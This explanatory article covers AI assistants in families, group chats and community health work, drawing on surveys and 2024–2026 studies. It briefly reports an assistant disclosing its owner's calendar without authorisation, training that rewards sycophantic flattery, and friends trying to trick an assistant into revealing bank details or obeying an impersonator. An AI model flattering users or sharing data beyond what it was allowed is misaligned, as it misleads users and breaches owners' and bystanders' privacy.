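# AI assistants in families and communities: trust, obligation and manipulation

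## What is a socially embedded AI assistant?

An AI assistant is a conversational AI system that answers questions or carries out tasks for people. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT and Amazon's Alexa, which people talk to through a speaker at home. Some users now bring such assistants into group conversations, pass on their advice about illness or money, and confide in them at night. A socially embedded assistant has a recognised place in the life of a person, family or group, so that other people adjust their conduct to it. Dependence alone is not enough, since a household can depend on its washing machine without anyone changing how they behave around it.

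### From reminders to the group chat

The New Yorker's *When A.I. is a member of the family* (2026) describes Roschelle, a mother in Ohio who bought an Alexa when her two daughters were five and six because she could no longer keep track of their appointments on sticky notes. For years the device set timers, played music and announced when to leave for school. In the late summer of 2025, it began to compliment her taste in songs. Amazon had moved millions of devices to a new AI system, Alexa+. Roschelle had not noticed any announcement, though Amazon told the magazine that it had notified subscribers and explained how to opt out. She started to tell the assistant, called Sapphire, about her dreams and worries. In its replies, it mentioned her favourite band, her football team and that December is hard for her.

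Roschelle confided in private, while *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes the further step of putting an assistant among friends. Borges, an engineer, built an assistant called Liv on top of Anthropic's language model Claude. Liv checked his calendar and phoned a restaurant to book him a table. He gave it a phone number and a portrait, and added it to nine group chats with about fifteen to twenty people in them. In one, a friend was hurt that Liv had not reacted to a photo of her baby, and asked it why.

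The assistants in these two cases play three roles. In the chat with the baby photo, Liv is a member of the group. People address it, joke with it and notice when it stays silent, including people who had no part in setting it up. When Liv phones the restaurant, it is an intermediary, because Borges learned from Liv what the restaurant had agreed to. A table booking is easy to confirm. An assistant becomes a trusted intermediary when people use it to obtain, interpret or pass on information that they cannot easily check, such as what a blood test means. Sapphire is a companion when it listens to Roschelle's dreams, and other users go further and describe their assistants as partners or relatives.

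The roles describe how people use an assistant, and the product's label is a poor guide to that. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and of Replika, which its maker sells as a companion, and interviewed 30. Some Replika users had it help with their writing, and some ChatGPT users confided in it. The Boston Globe (2025) reported that DiNello, a Connecticut woman, had used ChatGPT only to edit her LinkedIn profile until one winter day, when she told it that she felt alone. Borges and Gill insist that Liv is not a companion product and that companion-like attachment was a side effect.

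### What makes a continuing relationship possible

Four features largely determine whether an AI assistant is socially embedded. In commercial products, the provider (the company that runs the assistant and can change or withdraw it) has final control over all four.

An assistant's persona is the name, manner and apparent character it presents to users. Much of it can be plain text. Liv's character is described in a configuration file called SOUL.md, which includes the words "sharp, sardonic, terse", and the software sends such instructions to the language model along with the conversation. Borges wrote Liv's persona himself, while Replika's users choose a name, an avatar and a type of relationship from what the company offers. But users have limited control, as in Roschelle's case, where Amazon changed the manner of a device she had owned for years.

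An assistant has continuity between conversations because the product around the language model stores information about the user and feeds relevant pieces back in. The model by itself carries nothing from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory changed. From April 2024, the system wrote short notes, mostly when given a clear cue such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats and compiles memories without any request. The 2026 version also revises memories as time passes, so a planned trip to Singapore is later recorded as a past one.

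Users have some control over what ChatGPT remembers. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, they can read a summary of its memories, correct it, delete it or switch memory off, and a parent can manage supported settings on a linked teenager's account. But the summary may leave things out, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and the option "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place. ChatGPT could therefore draw on a user's divorce in its answers even if the summary doesn't mention the divorce.

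Personalisation means using stored details about a user to shape a reply. OpenAI illustrates it with a request for help planning a few free days in Singapore. ChatGPT suggests a tour of the famous sights without memory, but with memory it plans around wildlife photography, quiet dinners and a hotel with strong air conditioning. The user can state preferences, but the provider's software selects which stored details are relevant. This is convenient for planning a holiday, but when a reply draws on the fact that a user finds Decembers difficult, the user can feel known.

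Before any of this, developers train the assistant on user approval. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers from a model and mark the one they prefer. Engineers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the assistant until its answers get high predicted scores. Providers can add feedback from ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up. The method makes assistants pleasant and usually more helpful. It can also reward flattery, because people do not reliably prefer the answer that is good for them. The resulting tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy. Individual users have almost no control over this training. Holders of personal ChatGPT accounts can refuse to let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models, but they cannot choose what the company rewards.

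### The parties

A conversation with an assistant looks like a meeting of two. There are at least three parties to it, and usually more.

An AI assistant's provider may have interests that differ from the user's. The security writer Bruce Schneier makes this point harshly in *AI and Trust*, calling internet services "double agents" that appear to work for their users while also working for their owners. He expects AI assistants to be worse because people will take them for friends. Even if that forecast is wrong, the assistant still depends on its provider, which can end its place in a group. OpenAI let people use ChatGPT together in group chats, then stopped the creation of new ones on 9 July 2026, as its *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* (2026) explains. Sometimes the provider is several companies. Borges configured Liv and holds its memory, but Anthropic trained the model and Meta owns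 WhatsApp, where most of the group chats took place.

An assistant can also affect people other than its user. The friend who posted the baby photo had not configured Liv, could not inspect its memory, and may not have realised that the picture could end up in a store owned by one member of the group. The same thing happens at home. Daniel Zhang of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told Axios for *AI moves into family life* (2026) that the unit of impact is often the family, since a device that one person chooses affects everyone in the household. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that a well-designed assistant has to answer to the competing claims of users, developers and society, so serving the user alone is not enough.

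### Trust and reliance

People say they trust their assistants, but it is not obvious what they mean. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in her 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust". Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. Baier observed that if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them, because they relied on him without trusting him. On her account, to trust someone is to depend on their good will, and so to accept that they could do harm with the power one has given them.

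Roschelle relied on Alexa for her morning reminder, and a missed reminder would have been a nuisance. Later Sapphire told her, "Your secrets are safe with me, Roschelle." If that turned out to be false, it would be more serious than a missed reminder.

Philosophers disagree about whether "betrayal" could be the right word. Some argue that trust in an AI system is a category error, because trust involves expectations about the other's motives and commitments, and AI systems have neither. On this view, people can rely on AI systems but cannot properly trust them. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) collect three replies to this argument in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*

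One reply is that many people know they are not dealing with a moral agent and still experience the relationship as one of trust. This is true, and it matters because these people are vulnerable in the way that trusting people are, but it does not show that the assistant is an appropriate object of trust. Another reply is that mere reliance suits things that behave regularly, which modern AI systems often do not, and that uncertainty is a hallmark of trust. This seems the weakest of the three replies, because unpredictability can also be a good reason to stop using something, as with an old ladder.

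The remaining reply is that people trust an assistant in a derived sense, through the people and organisations that build and check it. This one survives the objection, because a company can make commitments, break them and take responsibility for the result. Baier herself allowed that one can trust firms as well as human beings. Manzini and colleagues accordingly treat user trust as having two targets, the assistant and its developer, and ask of each whether it is competent and whether its aims, values or incentives fit the user's. On this view only Amazon can keep the promise that Sapphire made. (Amazon told The New Yorker that staff review an "extremely small fraction" of voice recordings and that it does not sell customers' personal data.)

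People may not draw the line between trust and reliance in the same place everywhere. Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange (2025), in *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI*, note that the Yoruba word translators use for trust is closer in meaning to dependability, and the Tswana word to an expectation that others will behave responsibly. They surveyed 157 people from 25 African countries with a professional or educational interest in AI, many of whom described trust in terms of communal relationships. Nine in ten had university degrees, so the survey is evidence about a professional class rather than Africans in general. Still, it is a reason not to assume that Baier's distinction holds in every language.

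Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Americans who use chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes. In the survey, 71% agreed that AI gives them good advice, and 36% agreed that it cares about their well-being. An opinion poll can't establish what people mean by "cares", but the two figures suggest that many of these users rely on their assistants and that a sizeable minority trust them in something like Baier's sense. The answers don't show whether users accept an assistant's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which researchers call calibrated trust.

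### Is the relationship parasocial?

Researchers often describe attachment to an assistant as a parasocial relationship. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea in 1956 to describe the bond between television audiences and performers, in which a viewer feels she knows a presenter who doesn't know she exists. They distinguished parasocial interaction, which happens during the programme, from the parasocial relationship, which lasts between programmes.

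The term "parasocial" is difficult to apply to AI assistants because they answer back. Borges and Gill discuss a 2025 review by Liu, who cautions that chatbots respond and adapt in ways the original concept did not cover. Liu also warns of the opposite mistake, that researchers may read a mutual relationship into the exchange because it is so lively. Borges and Gill keep the term, arguing that the television bond was parasocial because the viewer gave social standing to someone who did not return it, and that this remains true when the other side is a language model that replies.

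"Parasocial" is a fair name for a user's attachment to an AI assistant in that the care is not mutual. Manoli and colleagues found people deeply attached to chatbots while denying that the chatbots had real human qualities, which is close to what a devoted viewer might say of a television presenter. The term is less helpful for understanding influence, because it wrongly suggests that information flows only one way. An assistant with stored memory can use what someone said last Tuesday to adapt its replies today, which a presenter cannot do for a single viewer. A user's sense that the assistant gives something back (perceived reciprocity) has at least that much basis in how the product works.

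### How many people do this?

Published figures for the United States run from 4% of adults to 30%, mostly because researchers have counted different things.

The low figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). In February 2026, 4% of US adults said they ever use chatbots for companionship, 10% for emotional support or advice, and 20% for medical advice. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 20% of adults under 30 get emotional support or advice from chatbots, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over. For companionship, the shares are 7% and 1%.

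Elon University's figure is much higher, with 27% of adult internet users classed as "AI companion users". The term covers people who use chatbots at least occasionally and had used one in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including amusement. Two-thirds of the group had used a chatbot to entertain themselves, but only 38% had asked for advice on personal matters, 20% had turned to one when lonely and 9% had used one for romantic chat. Those last three groups make up roughly 10%, 5% and 2% of all adult internet users. The first two shares are close to Pew's 10% and 4%, so although their wording and populations differ, the surveys mostly agree when similar uses are compared.

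In a Bipartisan Policy Center survey cited in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), 3 in 10 adults used digital tools for mental health. Chatbots were only one of those tools.

All of these figures count any use, even a single instance, and readers can easily mistake them for measures of habit. Newsday described Elon's respondents as people who "regularly used AI for emotional and social queries", but the screening question does not establish regular use. Elon did ask about frequency, and 36% of the group use chatbots daily, but that figure covers use for any purpose. Someone who drafts emails with ChatGPT every morning and once asked it for a joke would count as both a companion user and a daily user.

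The figures for teenagers can be confusing in the same way. Newser's *She Thought a Predator Was After Her Girl. It Was a Chatbot* reports that roughly three-quarters of US teens have tried AI companions, including those who tried one only once, and that nearly a third use chatbots daily, including for homework. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports that when Pew asked teenagers about particular uses, 54% named schoolwork, 16% casual conversation and 12% emotional support or advice.

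Regular use is much harder to count. Manoli and colleagues studied only people who had spent more than three hours a week with ChatGPT or Replika for at least a month. But they recruited them through user groups and a paid research panel, so their work doesn't indicate how many such heavy users there are. Pew's 4% may be a reasonable guess at how many American adults ever turn to a chatbot for company, but none of these surveys can establish how many do so every week.

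## How do assistants enter families, group chats and online communities?

The surveys count people who opened a chatbot themselves. In a family or a group chat, one person usually makes that choice, and the others find out later or not at all. There is little research on these other people, and it is recent. Most of it comes from three studies published in 2026: an engineer's account of adding an assistant to his friends' chats, a set of interviews in Bangladesh, and a ten-day experiment with Japanese grandparents and grandchildren, which was the only one with a comparison group.

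### Liv joins nine group chats

Borges built Liv on his phone during a snowboarding holiday in Canada, and it went live on 8 February 2026. The next day he brought it into its first group chat. Liv had no account yet, so its replies appeared within his own messages, marked with a prefix. Three days later he bought it a phone number. Its new account had no profile picture, while his friends all had one, so Liv got a portrait too. Borges and Gill report that each of these steps solved a practical problem. By the time they collected their data, Liv was in seven WhatsApp groups and two Signal groups.

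Borges asked permission to add Liv in some groups but not in others. In one, he asked each member by name. In another, someone's first response was "who da fuck is Liv?" The Portuguese-speaking group went quiet, and Borges said everyone had become shy. One group existed only for its members to try to break Liv.

The groups then worked out how to treat Liv, mostly by testing its limits. One participant opened with "show me your boobs", moved on to asking for Borges's bank details, and by the end of the same session was writing "this is gold". Others tried to get gossip about Borges or commit him to expensive restaurant bills. Somebody posed as him to give Liv orders, which failed because the software checked the message's metadata against the claimed identity. But one friend didn't want to know how Liv worked, and told Borges that he was "ruining the magic" when he began to explain. When someone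 summoned Meta AI, the assistant that Meta supplies with WhatsApp, a member of the group told it "you're excused, please leave" while Liv stayed. Borges and Gill suspect that people rank assistants and defend the ones they know, but they acknowledge that this exchange is their only evidence.

Liv's manners come partly from its software. Liv runs on OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI agents, whose default instructions cover group chats. According to these, the agent is "a participant, not their voice or their proxy". *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) prints a more detailed version, in which the agent should reply when someone asks it a question or when a joke fits naturally, and stay silent when people are only bantering or someone else has already answered. Borges could edit any of this, but anyone who installs such software starts with etiquette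 that strangers wrote. A default of keeping quiet during small talk could be enough to produce the silence over the baby photo, which hurt his friend.

Two problems came up that had no settled etiquette. First, when a friend proposed lunch on a Friday, Liv told the group that Borges was free that day apart from a family call at 11pm, though he had not authorised it to share his calendar. Second, Liv arranged lunches for the group with his credit card and email account, and the friends could not tell whether a message came from an order he had just issued, an instruction he had left running for weeks, or neither. This makes it hard to know whom to complain to, and it gives the owner an easy excuse, since he can always blame Liv.

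### What the friends said, and how Borges changed his mind

Twelve of the fifteen to twenty people in the groups filled in an online form about Liv. None of them called it just a tool without qualification. One described it as Borges's executive assistant, another as a "second brain", and another as an "independent entity". A friend who insisted that Liv was "still a bot" also agreed that it was "one of us" and predicted that the group would "100% notice" if it disappeared. Technical knowledge made no obvious difference, as Borges and Gill found that the two respondents who work on AI systems for a living used the same kind of language as the rest.

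One respondent, who had worried about their personal information at the start, asked Liv for gossip as a test and relaxed when it refused. This is a reasonable test of a person's discretion, but it reveals little about what a program stores, because an assistant can decline to repeat a secret and still keep a record of it.

Three of the twelve went on to build their own assistants, and one introduced hers to her parents. Borges and Gill call this "parasocial contagion". "Contagion" may be too strong a word for three people in one circle of friends, at least two of whom would probably have tried a new gadget that a friend was enthusiastic about. But the case suggests that assistants can enter families through friends, which surveys of individual users would miss.

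Borges's own view of Liv also changed. He had used ChatGPT, Claude and similar products every day for years without feeling much about them, and when he was alone with Liv, he thought of it as his assistant. Then one friend called it "wonderful" and another checked on it after an outage, which made Liv start to seem more real to him than any technical feat had. He wrote that if his friends were treating Liv as an entity, "maybe I was already doing the same without noticing".

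Borges's friends knew that he had built Liv and was proud of it. Some of the warmth he took as evidence about Liv may have been kindness to him, or a game they enjoyed playing with him. This reading and the more flattering one could both be partly right, and the study cannot separate them because everyone in it is his friend.

The study has other weaknesses, most of which Borges and Gill disclose. Borges built the assistant, lived with it, chose the excerpts and coded them alone. He also runs Liv4All, a company that sells subscriptions to assistants of the same design. The study doesn't include people who declined to be in a chat with Liv or drifted away once it arrived. Borges analysed six of the nine groups, chosen partly for how much interaction they contained, so groups in which Liv got little response would have been more likely to be left out. He says that the chats have become livelier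 since Liv joined, but concedes that this may be novelty. The study is good evidence that a person can feel snubbed by a friend's software, but not of how many people would.

### Advice that reaches relatives who never asked for it

Everyone in those chats could see Liv, but an assistant on one person's phone can also affect a household. For *Who Guides Whom?*, Biswas, Tuhin and colleagues (2026) interviewed 38 adults from Muslim families across all eight administrative divisions of Bangladesh about religion, care and technology. AI was one topic among several, and the findings on it come from a handful of people.

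One mother said she takes any problem she has to ChatGPT. When her son's teacher complained that he was inattentive and mumbled to himself in class, ChatGPT suggested that she spend more time with him, talk to him and tell him stories. She did this for some days and thinks he now mumbles much less. She also pastes in hurtful Facebook messages and asks how to respond, so the people who wrote them receive replies that ChatGPT helped shape.

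The boy never used the assistant, but his days changed because his mother followed its advice. Many grandmothers would also have recommended what it suggested, more time and more stories. Biswas and colleagues call an AI system in this position a "relational intermediary": it influences how one person understands and treats another while dealing with only one of them. The case clearly shows how an assistant can affect someone who doesn't use it. It is much weaker evidence that the advice worked, since only the mother judged the result and children's habits change anyway.

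In other families, particular relatives judged AI output. One woman's family shared a picture of a Qur'anic verse in a group, then noticed mistakes in it and suspected that AI had generated it. She said that older people such as her mother-in-law tend to accept anything about Islam without checking. Another woman thought she was more sceptical than her parents, who did not really know what AI-generated material was. Biswas and colleagues argue that authority in these families depends on the subject. Parents and grandparents are still the people to ask about religion and conduct, while their children judge links, scams and synthetic images. One father got a call from someone who claimed to be from his pilgrimage agency, offered him a refund of 67,000 taka and asked for his bank details. He phoned his daughter, who recognised the fraud.

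This picture of trusting elders and careful children may partly reflect the sample, since 26 of the 38 interviewees were 30 or younger. Elders also don't always accept what a younger relative finds online. One man's mother travelled to study gatherings without a male relative, and he showed her a video in which a religious teacher said women should not do this. She replied that the teacher was wrong and still wanted to go. She might well have responded the same way to an answer from ChatGPT.

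The best example of a family limiting an assistant's place comes from a mother who worried that people become emotionally dependent on AI. She let her children use it but changed the settings so that it would respond critically instead of agreeing with everything, and address them in a professional tone instead of as a friend. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a sign that families "discipline" AI into an acceptable role, but one mother is weak evidence for a claim about families. The researchers interviewed no children, so it is unknown whether hers noticed the difference or changed the settings back.

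Her rules dealt mainly with intimacy. The interviews contain less about authority, though some relatives checked religious material against sources they already trusted, and some participants felt uneasy about how much everyday judgement to hand over. Biswas and colleagues propose that an assistant consulted about a family matter should state its uncertainty, offer more than one interpretation and leave the decision to the people involved, but nobody in the study had an assistant that worked this way.

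### Carrying news between grandparents and grandchildren

Interviews cannot establish whether an assistant changes a family relationship, because the relationship might have changed anyway. In *Dialogue Agents that Share Family Information to Strengthen Grandparent–Grandchild Relationships*, Mitsuno, Ban and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 104 people in Japan, in 52 pairs of a grandparent and a grandchild who lived apart. (The paper's conclusion gives the number of pairs as 104, which is the number of people.) The grandparents were 77 on average and the grandchildren 22.

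For ten days, a chatbot on LINE, Japan's most popular messaging app, wrote separately to grandparents and their grandchildren about five times a day. It asked how they had slept, what they had eaten for lunch, where they were, how the day had gone and what they planned for tomorrow. Each exchange took about a minute. In half of the grandparent-grandchild pairs, the chatbot sometimes passed on what the other person had told it. When one grandparent wrote about being at home and cleaning the shoe rack, the chatbot replied that it had heard the grandchild was also spending time at home the other day. Everyone in these pairs knew beforehand that the chatbot might pass on parts of their conversations, and each person received between 4 and 20 pieces of news about the other, 11.6 on average. The remaining pairs used the same chatbot without the family news.

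The clearest difference was in reminders, which the chatbot sent when someone had not answered for six hours. The median grandparent in the sharing group needed no reminders in ten days, compared with one in the other group (p = .013). Grandchildren showed no reliable difference. Neither generation replied significantly faster or expressed more interest in continuing to use the chatbot. Only one of the six comparisons was positive, and it would not remain significant after the usual correction for running six tests. It is plausible that grandparents answer more readily when there might be news of a grandchild, but the experiment supports this only weakly.

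The most important question for families is whether sharing news affects how close people feel, and the two kinds of evidence disagree. Participants rated their closeness to each other on a standard scale before and after, and sharing news made no measurable difference. Mitsuno and colleagues also asked them to describe in their own words how the connection had changed, and twenty coders who did not know the study's purpose sorted the answers.

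| | Sharing group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Grandparents who described a closer connection | 14 of 26 | 4 of 26 |
| Grandchildren who described a closer connection | 16 of 26 | 6 of 26 |
| Change in closeness scale due to sharing | none detected | – |

These are large differences, and the comments behind them are believable. One grandparent wrote, "It made me want to see them." But the question invited people to say how the chatbot had affected the relationship, and those who had been getting family news all week had an obvious answer to give. The scale may have missed a real effect, because its results covered only 29 of the 52 grandparents. The researchers excluded the other 23 for failing an item that told them which answer to tick. The claim that the chatbot brought families closer therefore rests entirely on the written answers. It may be true, but a longer trial that counted phone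 calls and visits would test it better than either measure.

Anxiety scores fell for grandparents and grandchildren in both groups, but depression scores did not change. Sharing made no detectable difference to anxiety, and every pair had a chatbot, so there is no way to tell whether the daily chats calmed people or whether they would have felt calmer by the tenth day anyway.

### How a tool gains a social place

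These cases suggest a rough sequence. Someone introduces the assistant, it gets a name, people use it repeatedly, they make rules about its conduct, and eventually they notice when it is missing. No study has followed a group through all five steps, and the order varies. Liv had a name before it was introduced to anyone, and the Bangladeshi mother skipped the first step by never introducing ChatGPT to her son.

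Rule-making has the strongest evidence of the five, because researchers have found it wherever they have looked, with rules made by friends in a chat, a worried mother and the programmers behind a template. Repeated use is also well documented over short periods. The Japanese chat logs record it message by message, and even the 28 people who failed the attention check sent an average of 119 messages each. However, they had agreed to take part in an experiment, and a chatbot prompted them all day. Liv's friends kept talking to the assistant for two months without any such arrangement, which is better evidence of habit, though from far fewer people.

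It is still unknown whether asking first when an assistant joins a group changes how people later treat it. Borges asked first in some groups and not in others, but the groups also differed in language, purpose and sense of humour, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of asking.

The evidence that naming an assistant brings people closer to it is weak. One of Liv's respondents said that "I asked ChatGPT" makes her think of a service, whereas a name brings people closer to an agent. She compared this to naming her unborn son. Early customers of Liv4All named their assistants without prompting, and chose Balthazar, Stevie and Xena. But people also name things because they already like them. Borges's motorcycle has the same name as his assistant, yet people haven't shown the motorcycle the same concern. People can also rely on an assistant without giving it a personal name. The mother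 in Bangladesh consults what she calls "GPT" about everything from her son to her Facebook messages. Liv acquired its name, face, phone number and memory within a few weeks, so we can't tell from its case which of them mattered.

In these groups, the evidence that people notice an assistant's absence is mostly anecdotal. After one outage, a friend wrote to Liv, "just checking you're okay", and later explained that they would never check on an app that had crashed. Borges never removed Liv, so the prediction that the group would notice its removal is untested. There is somewhat more evidence that people respond to lapses. When a friend asked Liv on Borges's birthday what day it was, it answered "Valentine's Day", and the friend was visibly annoyed. People can also feel an obligation to the assistant. The title of *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (Johnson, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes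 from a participant in a group discussion who felt guilty about having left the AI out.

### May one member say yes for everyone?

Group members often make decisions for the rest, such as bringing a new partner to dinner or forwarding a funny message, and few people demand a vote. A family that voted on every use of a chatbot would soon give up voting. The mother who consulted ChatGPT about her son did roughly what parents have long done with magazines and relatives. So there is a fair case for letting one member bring in an assistant, provided the others can see that it is there and can object.

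The case is much weaker when the assistant stores what it reads. Borges and Gill distinguish consenting to an assistant's presence from consenting to let it process what people write. The woman who posted the baby photo had agreed to Liv's presence when Borges asked, but nobody had explained to her what it could store. Friends who teased Liv or confided in it to test its limits also added to its memory. Borges and Gill suggest that most of them pictured something like a private conversation with ChatGPT, in which any memory belongs to the person talking.

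Borges already had the photo on his phone and could have pasted it into any chatbot, but he would have had to decide to do it. Liv took in everything in the chat without anyone deciding that it should, and its software could bring up in one conversation what it had stored from another. OpenClaw addresses half of this problem by instructing its agents to load the owner's long-term memory file only in direct chats with the owner. This keeps the owner's secrets from friends in a group chat, but it doesn't stop the owner from learning through the assistant what those friends have said elsewhere.

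Other designs give each person a say. *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a feature that required every participant to accept an invitation. ChatGPT did not use anyone's personal memory in the group and formed no new memories from it. When someone added people to an existing conversation, the software made a copy so that the original stayed private. Keeping the group out of the assistant's memory comes close to solving the problem, but OpenAI is now retiring the feature. Some customers had also wanted ChatGPT to use personal memory in groups. In *Feature Request*, a post on the company's forum, one complained that ChatGPT treated the creator of a group "like a stranger instead of the central user" and asked that the creator's memory alone load automatically. Others who pay for an assistant and train it to their taste may also object to sharing it equally.

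*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) describes SocialBot, a research system in Microsoft Teams that gives people finer control. Each person tells it in plain language what it may pass on about them, and can change these rules later. For example, a user named Karli can say that it must share her likes about AI, and it consults that rule when a colleague asks what she likes. A rule like this would have prevented the remark about Borges's family call, if he had thought to make one. But the rules only cover what the assistant repeats, so a person who forbids all sharing could still have no control over what it stores. In the Japanese experiment, both relatives agreed in advance to the sharing, but neither could choose which details were shared. That is probably fine for news about lunch, but Mitsuno and colleagues accept that more private topics would need detailed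 controls.

Some online communities, whose members may never have met, make decisions about bots collectively. Borges and Gill describe Botender, a system with which communities on the chat platform Discord design their bots together by discussing example cases. Others don't admit bots. Discourse, which makes forum software, runs a discussion site whose policy is that AI systems and bots must not create accounts or post there, "ever". The policy is in a text file meant for AI systems to read, so compliance depends on the cooperation of whoever builds the bot. In the thread *Discourse integration with Openclaw bot*, someone quoted the policy to a user who had connected Openclaw to Discourse, and asked whether his bot would check the file first and obey it.

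One member's decision seems enough to add an assistant that answers only when addressed and stores nothing. If the assistant reads and stores the whole conversation, each member should agree separately after learning what it keeps and who can search it. People who join later should get the same explanation. Borges and Gill add that members should be able to limit or silence an assistant without going through its owner. This matters most in families, where members can't easily leave a chat if relatives use it to announce births and funerals.

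Borges asked more carefully than most people would, but he did not meet this demanding standard. He made the same omission in his research. His friends first agreed only to fill in a form, and he asked later whether he could analyse their messages. All thirteen people concerned said yes, including the mother, who read the passages about her and requested no changes. Perhaps none of them minded, but they may also have found it hard to refuse a friend who had already written the paper.

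## When does an assistant become a trusted intermediary, and is the trust well placed?

The mother in Bangladesh who asked ChatGPT about her son could read the answer herself. Many people instead get information through what researchers call intermediated use, in which someone comfortable with a device finds and explains information for a person who cannot read, cannot work the device or cannot afford one. *Supporting Contraceptive Decision-Making in the Intermediated Pharmacy Setting in Kenya* (Orii, Cheruiyot and colleagues, 2025) collects examples that don't involve chatbots. Mobile-money agents in Tanzania helped owners of basic phones use a new app, phone shops in India passed on health education videos, and pharmacies and grocers in Bangladesh put very poor customers in touch with cheap healthcare.

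These helpers choose what to look up and what to repeat, and their own opinions influence both choices. Orii and colleagues designed a contraception app for girls and young women in Kenya to use in a pharmacy's private room before speaking to the pharmacist. In workshops, the researchers found that pharmacists' beliefs and interests sometimes conflicted with their customers'. A pharmacist who disapproves of a method could talk a customer out of it just after the app has recommended it.

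An AI assistant usually doesn't replace the woman a family goes to for help. She asks it a question, interprets the answer and passes it on, so the family hears from someone they know and may never learn that she used a chatbot. The assistant becomes a trusted intermediary when she stops checking its answers.

### ASHABot

India has about a million Accredited Social Health Activists, or ASHAs, women who each serve roughly a thousand people in their own communities. They have a few weeks of training, and the government pays them by the task. They visit pregnant women, track vaccinations and hand out contraceptives. When they are unsure, they can ask a nurse-midwife, who has 18 months of training and often covers several villages.

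In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024) describe a chatbot they built with Khushi Baby, an Indian non-profit, to answer ASHAs' questions. An ASHA sends it a text or voice message in Hindi on WhatsApp. The software searches a collection of government handbooks and guidelines, and OpenAI's GPT-4 writes an answer from the passages it finds. If the passages don't contain an answer, the bot replies that it can't answer and forwards the question to several nurse-midwives. Once three have sent a relevant reply, the bot sends the ASHA the majority view. A nurse-midwife's answer enters the collection only after a doctor approves it.

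Before the launch, Khushi Baby's field workers checked the bot's replies to 374 test questions. They marked 290 as accurate (17 of them incomplete) and 9 as wrong. The other 75 replies were "I don't know". Excluding those, about 3% of the bot's answers were wrong. Two doctors who rated separate samples gave average accuracy scores of 94% and 85%.

Over 107 days in 2024, 20 community health workers (ASHAs) in Rajasthan sent ASHABot 1,761 messages, 1,040 of them by tapping follow-up questions that the bot had suggested. It replied "I don't know" to 264 clinical questions, about one in six. The nurse-midwives who were asked to answer these instead ignored most of the requests, because they got nothing for the extra work and some worried about looking ignorant. They agreed on answers to only 19 questions, after an average of 59 hours, and by then the ASHAs had usually found an answer somewhere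 else.

The ASHAs began by asking ASHABot questions they could already answer. When unsure of an answer, they sometimes checked it with a nurse-midwife, a doctor or a handbook. The answers proved correct, so they checked less. In interviews after two months, they said that if the bot and their nurse-midwife disagreed, they would be more inclined to believe the bot. They trusted the bot more because it told them when it couldn't answer, and because its welcome messages named the state health ministry as a partner. One ASHA explained that "whatever the government says is correct."

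By that stage, ASHABot was a trusted intermediary. The ASHAs' trust had a reasonable basis, because they had tested the bot themselves. But good answers to familiar questions are limited evidence that the bot can answer unfamiliar ones, which are the ones an ASHA needs help with. The interviews may also make the bot look better than it was. Ramjee and colleagues interviewed only ASHAs who had asked it at least ten questions. Khushi Baby paid for these ASHAs' mobile data, and one of its field workers had been phoning to encourage them.

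### How an error reaches a household

Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, showed ASHAs some deliberately wrong chatbot answers. According to one answer, a baby who misses the measles and rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. The ASHA who read this had never heard of this rule. But according to the message, another ASHA at her health centre had given the same advice, so she "didn't think twice" and assumed it was an update she had missed.

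Wadhwa and colleagues corrected the false answers at the end of each session. In ordinary work, the ASHA might have told a mother it was too late for the measles vaccine. The mother would have had little reason to doubt a health worker she knew, and the child would have gone unprotected. The ASHA was the only person in this chain with the training to catch the mistake. Relatives can check an AI answer, as some did in the Bangladeshi families, only if they know it came from an AI.

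Errors can also arise before the assistant writes an answer. Three of the nine wrong answers in ASHABot's pilot came from inconsistencies in government-approved documents, for example over dosage. In one voice message, speech recognition software transcribed the Hindi word for weight as the word for a devotional song, and the nurse-midwives caught the mistake by listening to the original recording.

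A chatbot can also spread an error further than a person could. A mistaken nurse-midwife misleads the villages she covers, but a chatbot that draws on a faulty document could mislead every ASHA who asks about that topic. One ASHA played the chatbot's answer about protecting newborns from heatwaves aloud to 16 or 17 colleagues. Others asked it questions on behalf of ASHAs who were not in the study.

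Sometimes the assistant's answer reaches the household directly. Two women were reluctant to have a contraceptive injection because they had heard it causes permanent infertility. Their ASHA showed them ASHABot's reply that it does not, and both came for the injection the next morning. Ramjee and colleagues present this as a success, and correcting a frightening rumour is good. But *We Are Tired of Explaining* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging such conversations by whether the woman agrees. India has a history of coercive population control, and ASHAs receive a payment for each sterilisation client they counsel and follow up. When Sehgal and colleagues gave 20 ASHAs a chatbot for rehearsing difficult conversations, several suggested playing its audio to family members, which could easily turn a training tool into a way of persuading patients.

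### Measuring whether trust is well placed

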